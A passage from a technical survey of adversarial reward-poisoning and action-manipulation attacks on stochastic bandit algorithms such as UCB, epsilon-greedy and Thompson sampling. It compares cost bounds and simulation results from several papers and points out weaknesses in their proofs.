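The 2β term covers the error in the target's average, so the apparent gap never falls below Δ_0 while the error bounds hold. UCB returns to arm i only if its bonus is larger than that gap, which limits the arm to

N_i(T) ≤ 2 + 9σ² log T / Δ_0²

pulls. This is the rough count for a gap of Δ_0, plus 2. The cost on arm i is at most N_i · (Δ_i + Δ_0 + 4β(N_i)).

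If the attacker sets Δ_0 = σ, the total cost is O((Σ_i Δ_i) · log T + σK log T), again ignoring log log T factors. The noise term is of order log T, compared with √log T against epsilon-greedy. This difference comes from the choice of Δ_0, not from an advantage of UCB. As with the oracle, a larger margin means fewer pulls and often a lower total cost.

### Two-arm experiments

Jun and colleagues tested both attacks on two arms with normally distributed rewards: a target arm with mean 0 and another with a higher mean. In the epsilon-greedy example described earlier, the learner picked the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without it. Random exploration again accounted for nearly all the rounds under attack that went to the other arm.

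The attack's cost, measured over 100,000 rounds and averaged over 1,000 runs, grew in proportion to log t, and more steeply when the lead was larger. With more noise, the cost took longer to settle into this pattern, as expected from the bound, in which the σ√log T term matters at first and the log T term overtakes it later.

Under attack, UCB picked the target arm in all but 2 of ten million rounds, whereas it picked that arm in only 156 rounds without an attack. One of the two pulls of the better arm was unavoidable, since UCB starts by trying every arm once. Attacking the other pull was enough to stop UCB from picking the better arm for the rest of the run.

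The size of β early in the run helps explain this. In the experiment δ was 0.05, so with σ = 0.1 and one pull of the target, 2β is about 0.62. After ten million rounds, UCB's bonus for an arm with two pulls is about 0.85. Ignoring noise, any Δ_0 above 0.23 would therefore make the first attack large enough to last the whole run. Jun and colleagues observed the same pattern in the costs, which jumped early and then grew slowly. They also found that the cost fell as Δ_0 increased.

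### Reducing the cost to the square root of log T

If the attacker knows T, it can set Δ_0 to 3σ√log T, the largest bonus UCB can give, which occurs when an arm has one pull. The bound above then allows only three pulls of each non-target arm. Jun and colleagues showed that a Δ_0 of order σ√log T reduces the dominant term of the cost to σK√log T. The attacker still has to offset the leads, but only in a fixed number of rounds, so their contribution to the cost stops growing with T.

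*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives an even simpler version. Suppose the learner tries the target first. The first time it tries each other arm, the attacker lowers only that reward, to more than 3σ√log T below the target's, plus a constant multiple of σ as a safety margin. With high probability the learner never returns to those arms, and the attack is over after K rounds.

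Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker could do as well without knowing T. Zuo showed that it can. The latest version of the paper, revised in 2024 and renamed *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, replaces the fixed Δ_0 with a margin that grows with the arm's own pull count, 3σ · exp(N_i). UCB's bonus in round t is never more than 3σ√log t. Once exp(N_i) has reached √log t, the learner has no reason to return before round t, so it pulls each non-target arm at most ½ log log t times, rounded up. For a million rounds that is 2, and it is still 2 for 10^23 rounds. The total cost is of order

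Kσ√log T + Σ_i Δ_i,

up to log log T factors. The attacker never has to choose a horizon because every return by the learner triggers a wider margin.

A similar margin works against Thompson sampling. Zuo studies a version that samples each arm's mean from a normal distribution with variance 1/N_i, whatever the actual noise. The margin therefore omits the factor σ, and the leading term of the attack cost is K√log T. Zuo compared the attacks over a million rounds on two arms, with the target arm's mean at 0. The table gives the average costs for five of the nine settings.

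| σ | Lead of the other arm | UCB, attack of Jun and colleagues | UCB, attack of Zuo | Thompson sampling, attack of Zuo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

The learner never pulled the non-target arm more than twice in any run with the new attacks. Attacking UCB takes much less total reward manipulation than attacking Thompson sampling when the noise σ is low, and slightly more when it is high, because only UCB's bonus scales with σ.

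The comparison overstates the new attack's advantage over the older one. Zuo does not say which Δ_0 the older attack used, but its attack costs are close to what the rough count gives for Δ_0 = σ, with about 124 pulls and each attack changing the reward by the lead plus σ. If the attacker had used the known horizon to set Δ_0 = 3σ√log T, the older attack's cost for σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 would have been at most about 6 for a lead of 0.1 and 12 for a lead of 2. Most of the improvement in the table comes from the wider margin, which the older attack could also have used. Zuo adds a way to get that margin without knowing T.

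### How little an attacker can spend

Zuo also proved that no reward attack on UCB can do fundamentally better. The theorem concerns two arms with normal rewards, where the better arm leads the target by Δ. If T is large enough and the attacker spends less than

Δ + 0.22σ√log T − 1,

then with probability 0.9 the learner picks the better arm in more than T/26 rounds.

The proof uses the last round in which the learner picks the target. At that point the better arm, with n pulls, must have a lower index than the target, whose bonus is nearly zero. The attacker must therefore have reduced the better arm's average reward by Δ plus some multiple of σ√(log T / n). Reducing an average over n rewards by that much requires a total reduction n times as large, or nΔ plus a multiple of σ√(n log T). Both terms increase with n, so the attacker minimizes the total reduction by allowing the learner as few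 pulls of the better arm as possible.

This settles how the cost grows, up to log log T factors, but is little help in estimating the cost of a particular attack. For σ = 2, a lead of 2 and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 2.6, while Zuo's attack had a cost of 31.0. For σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.1, the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

For Thompson sampling, the minimum total change to the rewards is also of order √log T. For epsilon-greedy it is of order log T. With two arms and an exploration rate of 2c/t, an attacker who changes the rewards by a total of at most cΔ log T / 6 fails with probability 0.8, meaning that the learner picks the better arm in more than a quarter of the rounds. The attacker cannot prevent random exploration, and must cancel the genuine reward from each exploratory pull of the better arm, which is Δ too high on average. The original attack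 on epsilon-greedy therefore already had the right order, and in the long run the attacker must change the rewards more against this learner than against UCB. Zuo proposes a defence that uses this by never letting exploration decay.

### When the attacker does not know the algorithm

The attacks so far use details of the learner's rule. Liu and Shroff designed one that does not. Whenever the learner picks a non-target arm i, their attacker subtracts

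max(0, genuine average of arm i − average of the target + β(N_i) + β(N_K)).

This is an upper confidence bound on the arm's lead. While the error bounds hold, the altered reward has a mean no higher than the target's. The attacker only assumes that the learner's regret is O(log T) with probability at least 1 − δ. Liu and Shroff's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner then picks the target in T − o(T) rounds at a cost of

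O( Σ_i (Δ_i + 4β(1)) · log T ),

where the sum runs over the non-target arms. The additional term 4β(1) is the price of uncertainty. For two arms with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it is about 1.2 per pull, which can be far more than the lead itself.

The logarithmic bound looks too optimistic for UCB, however. The attack has no fixed margin like Δ_0, so the apparent gap shrinks as the estimates improve. A regret guarantee of C log T assumes a fixed gap and does not cover this case, because C grows as the gap shrinks. The following calculation ignores noise and is not from the literature. After N pulls of arm i, the altered rewards average roughly 2β(N) below the target's mean, which for large N is about 4σ√(log N / N). UCB returns to arm i as long as its bonus, 3σ√(log t / N), is larger than this gap. The √N factors cancel, so UCB stops returning when 16 log N reaches 9 log t, which makes N grow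 like t^(9/16). The attack would still succeed, since t^(9/16) is much smaller than t, but its cost would not be logarithmic. Adding a constant to every subtraction would restore the logarithmic order.

In Liu and Shroff's simulations with two arms and 100,000 rounds, their attack had a higher attack cost than that of Jun and colleagues, slightly so against epsilon-greedy and much more so against UCB. They attribute the difference to the older attacks' use of the learner's rule.

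Liu and Shroff also considered learners that update only periodically, such as a news site that retrains every night. The attacker waits for a full batch of rewards, then alters it before the update, choosing the smallest changes, measured by the sum of their squares, that make the learner pick the target next with a chosen probability. For epsilon-greedy and UCB, this is a quadratic program with linear constraints, which standard software can solve. Thompson sampling leads to a harder problem, which they solve approximately using a convex approximation. In 1,000 trials with five arms and batches of 1,000 rounds, every attack succeeded. The square root of the sum of squared changes was below 10% of the same measure for the rewards with epsilon-greedy, 2% with UCB and 5% with Thompson sampling. These attacks control only the first choice after the update, so an attacker who wants lasting control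 may have to alter later batches too.

### When the attacker cannot see the choice

In *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021), the attacker cannot see which arm the learner picked, which is the other advantage the earlier attackers share. Like the attacker of Lykouris and co-authors, it must prepare its changes to all arms in advance. Rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The cost is the number of rounds in which the attacker changes any arm's reward, even if the learner picks a different arm.

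The attack has three phases.

1. For C_1 rounds, every arm returns 0. All arms look equally bad, so the learner keeps trying all of them and collects many zeros for each.
2. For C_2 rounds, the target returns 1 and every other arm returns 0. The learner moves to the target.
3. The attacker stops.

This attack raises the target's rewards only briefly, and the target's average later falls back toward its true mean μ_K. The zeros collected in the first phase keep the other arms' indices below μ_K. Xu and colleagues use a version of UCB with the bonus √(log T / N_i). An arm whose rewards were all 0 has an index equal to its bonus, which stays below μ_K once the arm has more than log T / μ_K² pulls. Giving K arms that many zeros takes about K log T / μ_K² rounds. The proven cost is O(K log T / μ_K²), and with probability at least 1 − 1/T the learner picks the target in all but O(K log T / μ_K²)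 rounds.

In their experiment, the arms had means of 0.9 and 0.8, the attacker's target was the second arm, and the learner ran for 50,000 rounds. The attacker used C_1 = 34, which is K log T / μ_K² for these values, and C_2 = 66. After 100 altered rounds, UCB almost never picked the better arm again. The same settings worked against Thompson sampling, while the attacker needed 300 altered rounds against a learner that explored at a constant rate ε. For that learner, the attack cost is of order Tε/μ_K + K, up to logarithmic factors, so it is sublinear in T only if the learner chooses a smaller ε for longer horizons.

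In the basic attack, the attacker must know the means to set C_1 and C_2. Xu and colleagues show that the attacker can instead estimate the target's mean during the first phase, from the genuine rewards it replaces, without changing the order of the cost. The cost still depends on the target's true mean, μ_K, and is high when μ_K is close to 0, which reflects the limits that bounded rewards impose.

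Choosing arms at random could help a learner against the older attacks, because an attacker who cannot see the choice would have to alter rewards in every round to carry them out. The three-phase attack removes this protection for learners that base their choices on empirical means and pull counts. Xu and colleagues prove that if such a learner favours arms with higher averages and fewer pulls, and has sublinear regret without an attack, then it suffers linear regret on some bandit problem under attack.

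They point out that this result does not apply to EXP3, a randomized algorithm that is designed for rewards an adversary sets in advance and does not rely on empirical means. But this protection depends on the attacker not seeing which arm the algorithm chooses. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) gives a reward attack that makes any no-regret algorithm for adversarial bandits pick the target arm in T − o(T) rounds, with an attack cost of o(T).

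## How action manipulation works and what it costs

Swaps cannot make an arm look worse than the worst arm, i_W, so an action attacker's strongest move against a non-target arm is to send all its pulls to i_W. An attacker who knows the arms' means can do this from the first round, which is the oracle attack Liu and Lai use as their benchmark. Otherwise, the attacker has to find the worst arm first.

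### The oracle attack

The oracle doesn't change pulls of the target arm K, but it makes every other arm appear to have mean μ_W, the true mean of the worst arm. Let D_j = μ_j − μ_W. Every non-target arm then has an apparent gap of D_K, and the attack works as long as D_K > 0, so any arm except the worst can be the target.

UCB picks each non-target arm roughly 9σ² log T / D_K² times. In the three-arm example with means 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, where arm 3 is the target, D_K is 0.3. With σ = 0.1 and T = ten million rounds, UCB picks each non-target arm about 16 times. The attacker needs to swap only the pulls of arm 1, because arm 2 is the worst arm and already returns the low rewards the attacker wants.

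The number of swaps does not depend on the mean of the arm under attack. If arm 1 had a mean of 0.55 instead of 0.9, the oracle attacker would still need 16 swaps. A reward attacker, by contrast, must change rewards by a larger total amount the further each arm's mean is above the target arm's.

Redirecting only some of the pulls of arm 1 increases the total number of swaps. Suppose the oracle redirects 80% of them. The arm's apparent mean is then 0.34 and its apparent gap 0.16, so UCB pulls it about 57 times, and the attacker makes 45 swaps instead of the 16 needed when every pull is redirected.

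*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) also considers an oracle attacker who swaps two actions. In bandit terms, the attacker plays the target whenever the learner picks the best arm, and the best arm whenever the learner picks the target. The target then looks best, so the learner comes to pick it in almost every round. But the attacker must then make a swap in almost every round, and because these swaps play the best arm, the learner's expected reward hardly falls. An attacker who leaves the target's pulls unchanged avoids both problems.

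### An attacker who has to learn

If the attacker does not know the arms' mean rewards, it faces its own bandit problem, in which it looks for the arm with the lowest mean. Its records are accurate, unlike the learner's, and whenever the learner picks the target arm, the attacker gets a sample of it without intervening. However, it can test other arms only in rounds when the learner picks a non-target arm, and a successful attack makes those rounds rare.

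This shortage partly corrects itself. If the attacker wrongly redirects pulls to a good arm, the non-target arms look good and the learner picks them more often. This gives the attacker more rounds to discover its mistake.

Liu and Lai's attack does nothing in the first K rounds, while UCB tries each arm once. The attacker thus sees one genuine reward from every arm. After that, it leaves the target alone and sends each non-target pull to the arm with the lowest lower confidence bound (LCB), which gives the attack its name:

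I_t^0 = the arm i that minimizes m_i(t−1) − β(N_i^0(t−1)).

Here N_i^0 is the number of rounds in which the environment actually played arm i, and m_i is the average reward from those rounds. Jun and colleagues use the same error bound β for reward attacks.

The attacker is looking for the worst arm, so it subtracts an uncertainty term, β, from each arm's average reward, whereas UCB adds one to find the best arm. If the attacker chose the arm with the lowest average, one unusually high reward from the worst arm could stop the attacker from ever choosing it again. Subtracting β makes the attacker return to arms it knows little about.

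In the three-arm example with δ = 0.05, β is about 0.33 after one play. Ignoring noise, the lower confidence bounds after the first three rounds are 0.57 for arm 1, −0.13 for arm 2 and 0.17 for arm 3. In round 4, UCB picks arm 1, and the attacker redirects the pull to arm 2. The learner records a reward of 0.2 under arm 1, whose average falls from 0.9 to 0.55. UCB tries the target in round 5 and returns to arm 1 in round 6. The attacker redirects this pull too, which lowers arm 1's average to 0.43, below the target's 0.5.

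In this example, the means are far apart relative to the noise, so the attacker identifies the worst arm immediately. Over ten million rounds, arm 1 gets about 21 pulls, of which the attacker swaps 20. That is four more swaps than the oracle needs, because of the one genuine reward of 0.9 from the first K rounds.

The attack does not use UCB's formula, and the details of UCB matter only in the proof. The attacker needs only σ, a value for δ and the learner's choices, and does not need to know T.

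### Why UCB abandons the other arms

The proof first bounds the error in the attacker's estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average m_i stays within β(N_i^0) of μ_i in every round, as with the reward attacker.

Next comes a limit on the attacker's mistakes. Suppose it sends a pull to some arm j that is not the worst. Then arm j must have had the lower bound of the two:

m_j − β(N_j^0) ≤ m_W − β(N_W^0).

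While the estimates hold, the right side is less than μ_W, and the left side is greater than μ_j − 2β(N_j^0). It follows that 2β(N_j^0) > D_j. Since β shrinks as arm j gets more plays, the attacker can make this mistake only while

N_j^0 < (8σ² / D_j²) · log(π² K t² / (3δ)).

An arm well above the worst one soon drops out of consideration, and one close to it takes longer.

The mixture formula turns this limit into a statement about what the learner sees. Each redirection to arm j instead of the worst arm adds D_j to the expected sum of the rewards recorded under arm i. The apparent mean of a non-target arm i is therefore at most

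μ_W + (1 / N_i) · Σ_{j≠W} (8σ² / D_j) · log(π² K t² / (3δ)).

One factor of D_j cancels because an arm close to the worst receives more redirections, but each does less harm to the attack. The sum grows only like log t, so the apparent mean falls towards μ_W as the learner pulls the arm. The learner's actual average also contains noise, which Liu and Lai account for using the bound described earlier, which includes the factor K.

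The last step concerns UCB. After a few rounds, its bonus for the target is at least as large as the possible error in the target's average, so the target's index is at least μ_K. UCB can then pick arm i only if that arm's index also reaches μ_K. This requires

D_K < a / √N_i + S / N_i,

where a / √N_i is UCB's bonus plus the noise term, and S is the attacker's search cost, the sum above. Both terms on the right shrink as N_i grows, so the inequality fails after a certain number of pulls. Solving it as a quadratic in √N_i gives that number.

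Liu and Lai's Theorem 1 multiplies the result by K − 1, the number of non-target arms. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this product is an upper limit on both the number of rounds in which the learner doesn't pick the target and the number of swaps the attacker makes. The theorem holds when T is at least (π² K / (3δ))^(2/5), which is only 14 rounds for ten arms and δ = 0.05.

The proof omits the genuine reward that each arm gets in the first K rounds. In the three-arm example, this reward accounts for the four extra swaps. It adds an amount that does not grow with T, so the order is still logarithmic. With very little noise, however, the stated bound can fall below the number of swaps the attack needs.

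### Reading the cost bound

Liu and Lai's Corollary 1 gives the order of the cost:

O( (K σ² log T / D_K²) · ( K + Σ_{j≠W} D_K/D_j + √(K · Σ_{j≠W} D_K/D_j) ) ).

The first factor is the oracle's attack cost. It contains the number of times UCB usually returns to an arm with an apparent gap of D_K, multiplied by the number of arms. Halving D_K quadruples this factor, so the attack cost is high when the target is only slightly better than the worst arm.

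The K inside the second pair of brackets comes from the noise in the learner's averages. The sum after it comes from the attacker's search for the worst arm, and is large when several arms are much closer to the worst arm than the target is. The square root combines the two and never exceeds the larger, so it does not affect the order of growth.

Taken literally, the corollary implies that with ten arms, an attacker who doesn't know the means has more than ten times the oracle's attack cost. The actual gap appears to be much smaller, and three changes to the proof, none of them made by Liu and Lai, show why.

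- The extra K disappears with the sharper noise bound described earlier.
- The limit on N_j^0 covers redirections to arm j from all non-target arms together. Theorem 1 charges the entire search to each non-target arm separately, so it counts the same mistakes K − 1 times.
- The sum treats every arm other than the worst as a mistake, even one that is almost as bad. If two arms tie for worst, one of its terms divides by zero, although an attacker who confuses two equally bad arms loses nothing.

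Counting a redirection as a mistake only if D_j exceeds D_K/2 repairs the last point. Redirections to the remaining arms still leave an apparent gap of at least D_K/2, and every term D_K/D_j left in the sum is then less than 2. With all three changes, the attack cost is of order Kσ² log T / D_K², plus a constant for the first K rounds. The oracle's attack cost is of the same order, so by this argument, not knowing the means increases the attack cost by only a constant factor.

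### Ten arms in simulation

Liu and Lai tested the attack on ten arms with normally distributed rewards and means from 1.0 down to 0.1 in steps of 0.1. The target arm had a mean of 0.2, so only one arm was worse and D_K was 0.1. They averaged results over 20 trials of ten million rounds each, with δ = 0.05.

With σ = 0.1, the attack made UCB pick the target in nearly every round. By the rough count, UCB would pick the target only two or three times in ten million rounds without an attack, and would pick the other nine arms about 1,300 times in total under attack. Theorem 1's upper bound on the cost in this case is about 27,000, which is about twenty times too high.

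Liu and Lai then raised σ to 0.3 and 0.5. The attack cost increased, and in each case it grew logarithmically with the number of rounds. The rough count gives about 12,000 non-target picks for σ = 0.3 and 33,000 for σ = 0.5. About a ninth of these are picks of the worst arm, which mostly need no swap. That leaves about 29,000 swaps for σ = 0.5, which agrees with Liu and Lai's plot of the cost, whose scale ends at 30,000.

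At σ = 0.5, the attacker knows almost nothing at first. After one play of each arm, β is about 1.8, twice the difference between the best and worst means. Even so, a rough calculation that ignores noise suggests the attacker sends only about 400 of the 33,000 pulls to arms other than the worst. These mistakes raise the apparent means of the non-target arms by about 0.004 on average, which is small compared with the apparent gap of 0.1.

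A second experiment isolates the cost of the search. Liu and Lai kept σ equal to D_K and tested both at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The oracle's cost depends only on the ratio σ / D_K, so it stays at roughly 1,200 swaps, while the sum Σ D_K/D_j rises from about 6 to about 25. The attack cost rose with the sum, as the corollary predicts. But the plot's scale ends at 1,500, so the search seems to have added a few hundred swaps at most.

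When D_K is 0.9, the target has a mean of 1.0, the highest of all ten arms, so UCB would have settled on it without an attack. The LCB attack doesn't check whether a swap is necessary. It redirects pulls even of arms that are already worse than the target, which makes UCB return to them less often but uses a swap each time. An attacker who cared only about the number of swaps could leave an arm alone once estimates showed that it was clearly worse than the target.

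### More than one acceptable target

An attacker may be satisfied with any of several arms, like a seller with three products on a shopping site. Liu and Lai extend the attack to this case. The attacker does not interfere when the learner picks an arm from the target set, and redirects every other pull to the arm with the lowest lower confidence bound. They say the cost is still of order log T, as long as the worst arm is not in the set.

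When there are several target arms, the attacker does not control which one the learner picks most. Feedback for the target arms is genuine, so UCB settles on the best of them. The number of actions the attacker has to change then depends on the gap between the best target and the worst arm. Adding a better arm to the target set widens this gap, so the attacker has to change fewer actions. In the ten-arm simulation with σ = 0.1, UCB picks each non-target arm about 145 times when the arm with mean 0.2 is the only target. If the arm with mean 0.6 is also a target, the apparent gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5 and the count falls to about 6. But the learner then mostly picks the arm with mean 0.6 and rarely picks the arm with mean 0.2.

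The condition on the worst arm looks stricter than necessary. If the target set contains both the worst arm and a better one, the attacker can redirect every pull of an arm outside the set to the worst arm, and the better target will still look best. The learner then picks an arm from the set in nearly every round, which is the attacker's goal.

### Learners other than UCB

Theorem 1 covers only UCB, but the oracle attack works against any learner with a regret guarantee. Every non-target pick appears to lose D_K, so by the earlier pull-count argument, a learner with expected regret of at most R(T) makes at most R(T) / D_K such picks in expectation. The expected number of swaps has the same bound, which is logarithmic in T for suitably tuned epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling, and of order √T for a learner whose regret grows like √T.

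Liu and Lai proved the corresponding result for episodic reinforcement learning, where a learner takes a series of actions in each episode and each action can affect the situation the learner faces next. A bandit is the special case with one situation and one action per episode.

The same paper gives an attack for an attacker who knows neither the environment nor the learner's algorithm. In the bandit case it reduces to nearly the same rule as the LCB attack, except that the attacker never redirects a pull to the target. For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem then bounds the cost, with probability at least 1 − 4p, by

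( R(T) + 2√(R(T) · log(1/p)) ) / D_K + 307 K log(2KT/p) / D_K².

This looks like the general result that Theorem 1 lacks, but R(T) now has to bound the learner's dynamic regret. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best arm in each round, whereas ordinary regret uses a single arm that is best throughout. The best arm can change while the attacker is still searching. For instance, if the attacker tests a good arm, all non-target arms briefly give higher rewards than the target. The usual guarantees for UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling assume fixed reward distributions, so they do not provide this bound.

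The constant is also very large. With ten arms, D_K = 0.1, p = 0.05 and ten million rounds, the second term alone is almost seven million. The theorem shows how the attack cost grows but gives little information about its size in attacks of realistic length.

A simple calculation suggests that the LCB attack should work against epsilon-greedy at logarithmic cost. This learner has no bonus for uncertainty, so it stops choosing an arm in exploitation rounds as soon as the arm's average falls below the target's. In the three-arm example, ignoring noise, two swaps achieve this for arm 1. After that, the attacker has to deal only with random exploration, which produces about c log T pulls of each arm. Liu and Lai have not published a proof of this, and their conference paper lists epsilon-greedy as future work.

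The closest experimental evidence comes from contextual bandits. Liu and Lai attacked contextual versions of epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling, each with ten arms and a million rounds. They used synthetic data, a set of real joke ratings and a set of real film ratings. The attacker did not know the arms' parameters. The table gives the average number of rounds, in thousands, in which each learner picked the target.

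| Learner | Data | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | synthetic | 2 | 973 |
| Epsilon-greedy | jokes | 6 | 939 |
| Epsilon-greedy | films | 3 | 935 |
| UCB | synthetic | 9 | 916 |
| UCB | jokes | 17 | 875 |
| UCB | films | 13 | 887 |
| Thompson sampling | synthetic | 5 | 918 |
| Thompson sampling | jokes | 18 | 863 |
| Thompson sampling | films | 10 | 825 |

Epsilon-greedy was the easiest of the three to steer. Thompson sampling did better than UCB on the film ratings but still picked the target in more than four fifths of the rounds. These results give little support to the suggestion in Liu and Lai's earlier paper that the extra randomness of Bayesian learners, such as Thompson sampling, might make them more resistant.

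Newer attacks on epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling do not fill the gap in the theory. Zeng and colleagues' attacks insert fake records into the learner's history and swap no arms. *Action-Manipulation Attack and Defense to X-Armed Bandits* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies an attack that does swap actions, but its learner chooses from a continuous range of options by searching a tree of smaller and smaller regions. The attacker keeps its own tree of lower bounds and makes the learner frequently pick regions containing the target, with an attack cost that grows more slowly than T.

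## Which targets each attacker can promote

Swaps can make an arm look as bad as the worst arm but no worse, which is enough to promote most targets. In the three-arm example with means 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, the attacker needs about 20 swaps in ten million rounds to promote arm 3. Arm 2 is much harder to promote because it is the worst arm. Redirecting every pull of arms 1 and 3 to arm 2 only makes all three arms look the same, so UCB spreads its pulls about evenly. The attacker then makes roughly 6.7 million swaps, and the learner still picks arm 2 in only a third of the rounds.

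To break the tie, the attacker has to make the target look better than it is by redirecting some of its pulls to the best arm. But a target that the learner picks almost all the time also collects millions of genuine rewards, which dilute the effect of each redirected pull.

### How far a logarithmic number of swaps goes

O(log T) swaps are enough to promote any arm except the worst. Theorem 2 of Liu and Lai states that, for δ < 1/2, even an attacker who knows all the means cannot use O(log T) swaps to make UCB pick the worst arm in more than T − O(T^α) rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. UCB therefore still picks the other arms on the order of T^α times.

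The strength of the theorem depends on α, which the two versions of the paper bound differently. In the 2020 preprint, Liu and Lai require α to be below 9/(64K). With ten arms and ten million rounds, T^α is then less than 1.26, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. The journal version states α ≤ 1, which is ambiguous. If α = 1, UCB would pick the other arms in a fixed share of all rounds, but a smaller α would guarantee much less.

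The journal proof supports α = 1. It compares N_K and N_O, the pull counts of the target and the best arm, at a round t in which UCB picks the target.

- If N_O is at least N_K/16, the target has had at most about 16/17 of the pulls so far.
- If N_O is below both N_K/16 and roughly t^(9/(64K)), the best arm has a very large bonus. The target can beat it only if swaps have raised the target's average, and O(log T) swaps can do this only while N_K is O(√(T log T)).
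- If N_O is below N_K/16 but above roughly t^(9/(64K)), the best arm's average is accurate enough to show its lead. O(log T) swaps can hide that lead only while N_K is O((log T)^(64K/9)).

One of these must hold the last time UCB picks the target, so for large T the worst arm gets at most about 16/17 of all rounds.

One more step, which Liu and Lai do not take, gives a much stronger result. If N_O is at least N_K/16 and N_K is much larger than log T, both arms have far more pulls than the attacker has swaps. Both averages are then close to the true means, and UCB would not pick the worst arm. So N_K is at most O(log T) when N_O is at least N_K/16. Combined with the other bounds, this means that O(log T) swaps cannot make UCB pick the worst arm more than O(√(T log T)) times, so the attack fails.

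All of this applies only to extremely long runs. With two arms and ten million rounds, (log T)^(64K/9) is about 10^17, far more than the number of rounds. A rough calculation better shows what the attacker would need in practice.

### The price of promoting the worst arm

Suppose the target is the worst arm and the attacker knows the means. The attacker redirects every non-target pull to the worst arm, and C of the target's own pulls to the best arm. Each of these C redirections adds D_O, the difference between the best and worst means, to the target's expected total reward. If the learner picks the target in nearly all T rounds, the target's apparent mean rises by about C·D_O/T. The target's apparent lead over every other arm is also about C·D_O/T, since the others all look like the worst arm.

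By the rough count, UCB then picks each of the other K − 1 arms about 9σ² log T · (T / (C·D_O))² times, and the attacker has to swap these pulls as well. The total number of swaps is

C + 9(K − 1)σ² log T · T² / (C²·D_O²).

More swaps in the target's rounds mean fewer in the others. The total is smallest when

C³ = 18(K − 1)σ² T² log T / D_O²,

which makes C of order T^(2/3) (log T)^(1/3). At this point the second term equals C/2, so the attacker uses two thirds of its swaps to raise the target and one third to keep the other arms down.

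In the three-arm example with σ = 0.1 and ten million rounds, the attacker must swap about 106,000 pulls of arm 2 and 53,000 pulls of the other arms to promote arm 2. That is about 8,000 times as many swaps as it needs to promote arm 3. These swaps give arm 2 an apparent gap of only 0.0074.

Liu and Lai analyze the same attack in their Proposition 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner picks non-target arms at least

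min{ (K − 1)σ² T² log(T/K) / (4(K·C·D_O + 6σ√(KT log(T/K)))²), T(K − 1)/K }

times, and the attack cost is at least this number plus C. Minimizing the bound on the cost gives their equation (15), in which C grows like the cube root of T² log T, as in the rough calculation. The text below the equation gives the order as T^(2/3) (log T)^(2/3), but the exponent of the logarithm should be 1/3. At ten million rounds, the two expressions differ by a factor of 2.5.

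Proposition 1 has the right dependence on T but not on K. The best C shrinks as the number of arms grows in its formula, but grows like K^(1/3) in the rough calculation. The proof allows for the learner picking the target in only T/K rounds, in which case the swaps would raise the target's average K times as much as in a successful attack. The proposition also requires T to exceed (π²K²/(12δ))⁴, which for δ = 0.05 is about 480 million rounds with three arms and 7 trillion with ten.

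Liu and Lai conclude that no effective attack exists when the target is the worst arm, which is too strong if success only requires a cost that grows more slowly than T. Proposition 1 bounds the cost from below, so it doesn't show whether the attack works, but a randomized version of the attack is easy to check. Whenever the learner picks the target, the attacker redirects the pull to the best arm with a fixed probability p = C/T. Every arm's feedback then comes from a fixed distribution, and the target has the highest mean, by p·D_O. UCB's usual guarantee limits the learner to on the order of log T / (p·D_O)² picks of each other arm. The random swaps add noise to the target's rewards, but very little when p is small. With the right p, the attacker can thus make the learner pick the worst arm in T − o(T) rounds with o(T) swaps.

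No action attack on UCB can improve on this order, although Liu and Lai do not prove it. Swaps cannot make any arm look worse than the worst arm, and C swaps cannot raise the target's average by more than C·D_O/T. UCB will therefore keep pulling the best arm as often as calculated, up to a constant factor. Nearly all of those pulls need a swap, because genuine rewards would quickly lift the best arm's average above the target's.

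A target that is only slightly better than the worst arm also takes many swaps to promote, because the number of swaps in the usual attack grows like 1/D_K². If arm 3 in the three-arm example were only slightly better than arm 2, the worst arm, only the pulls of arm 1 would need swaps. By the rough count, raising the target too would save swaps if its mean were less than about 0.0059 above the worst arm's, but the attacker would do better to leave the target alone if the gap were larger.

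### Two arms

With only two arms, the inferior arm is always the worst arm. An action attack therefore cannot promote it with as little manipulation as a reward attack does in the two-arm experiments.

Jun and colleagues needed to alter only one reward to make UCB pick the inferior arm in all but two of ten million rounds. If their arms differed by 0.1, as in their epsilon-greedy example, an action attacker would make about 460,000 swaps over the same horizon, by the rough calculation. UCB would still pick the better arm about 150,000 times. In another 307,000 rounds, it would pick the inferior arm, but the environment would play the better one.

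Adding a third arm makes the action attack much easier if that arm is worse than the target. If its mean is 0.1 below the target's, UCB would pick the best arm only about 145 times, so the attacker would need about 145 swaps instead of 460,000. On a platform where anyone can add an option, the attacker could supply this arm, for example by listing a product that nobody wants on a shopping site. How easy an action attack is therefore depends on the worst available arm, even if the learner almost never picks it.

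### When rewards have a lower limit

A reward attacker who can subtract any amount can promote any arm, including the worst. When rewards must stay in a fixed range, however, the lowest reward the attacker can show when the learner picks another arm is r_min, the lower end of that range. The apparent gap is then at most μ_K − r_min. For an action attacker, the corresponding limit is μ_K − μ_W.

In the three-arm example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target is arm 2, with a mean of 0.2. A reward attacker shows a reward of 0 for every pull of the other two arms. UCB then picks each of them about 36 times in ten million rounds, so the attacker has to alter about 73 rewards, while an action attacker has to make 159,000 swaps.

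The floor also limits attackers who insert fake records. In their work on fake data injection, Zeng and colleagues take the worst arm as their target because it is the hardest to promote. Their attacker waits until UCB has picked a non-target arm about log T / δ_0² times, where δ_0 is a setting of the attack, and then inserts fake records of that arm with reward r_min. It aims to bring the arm's average down to

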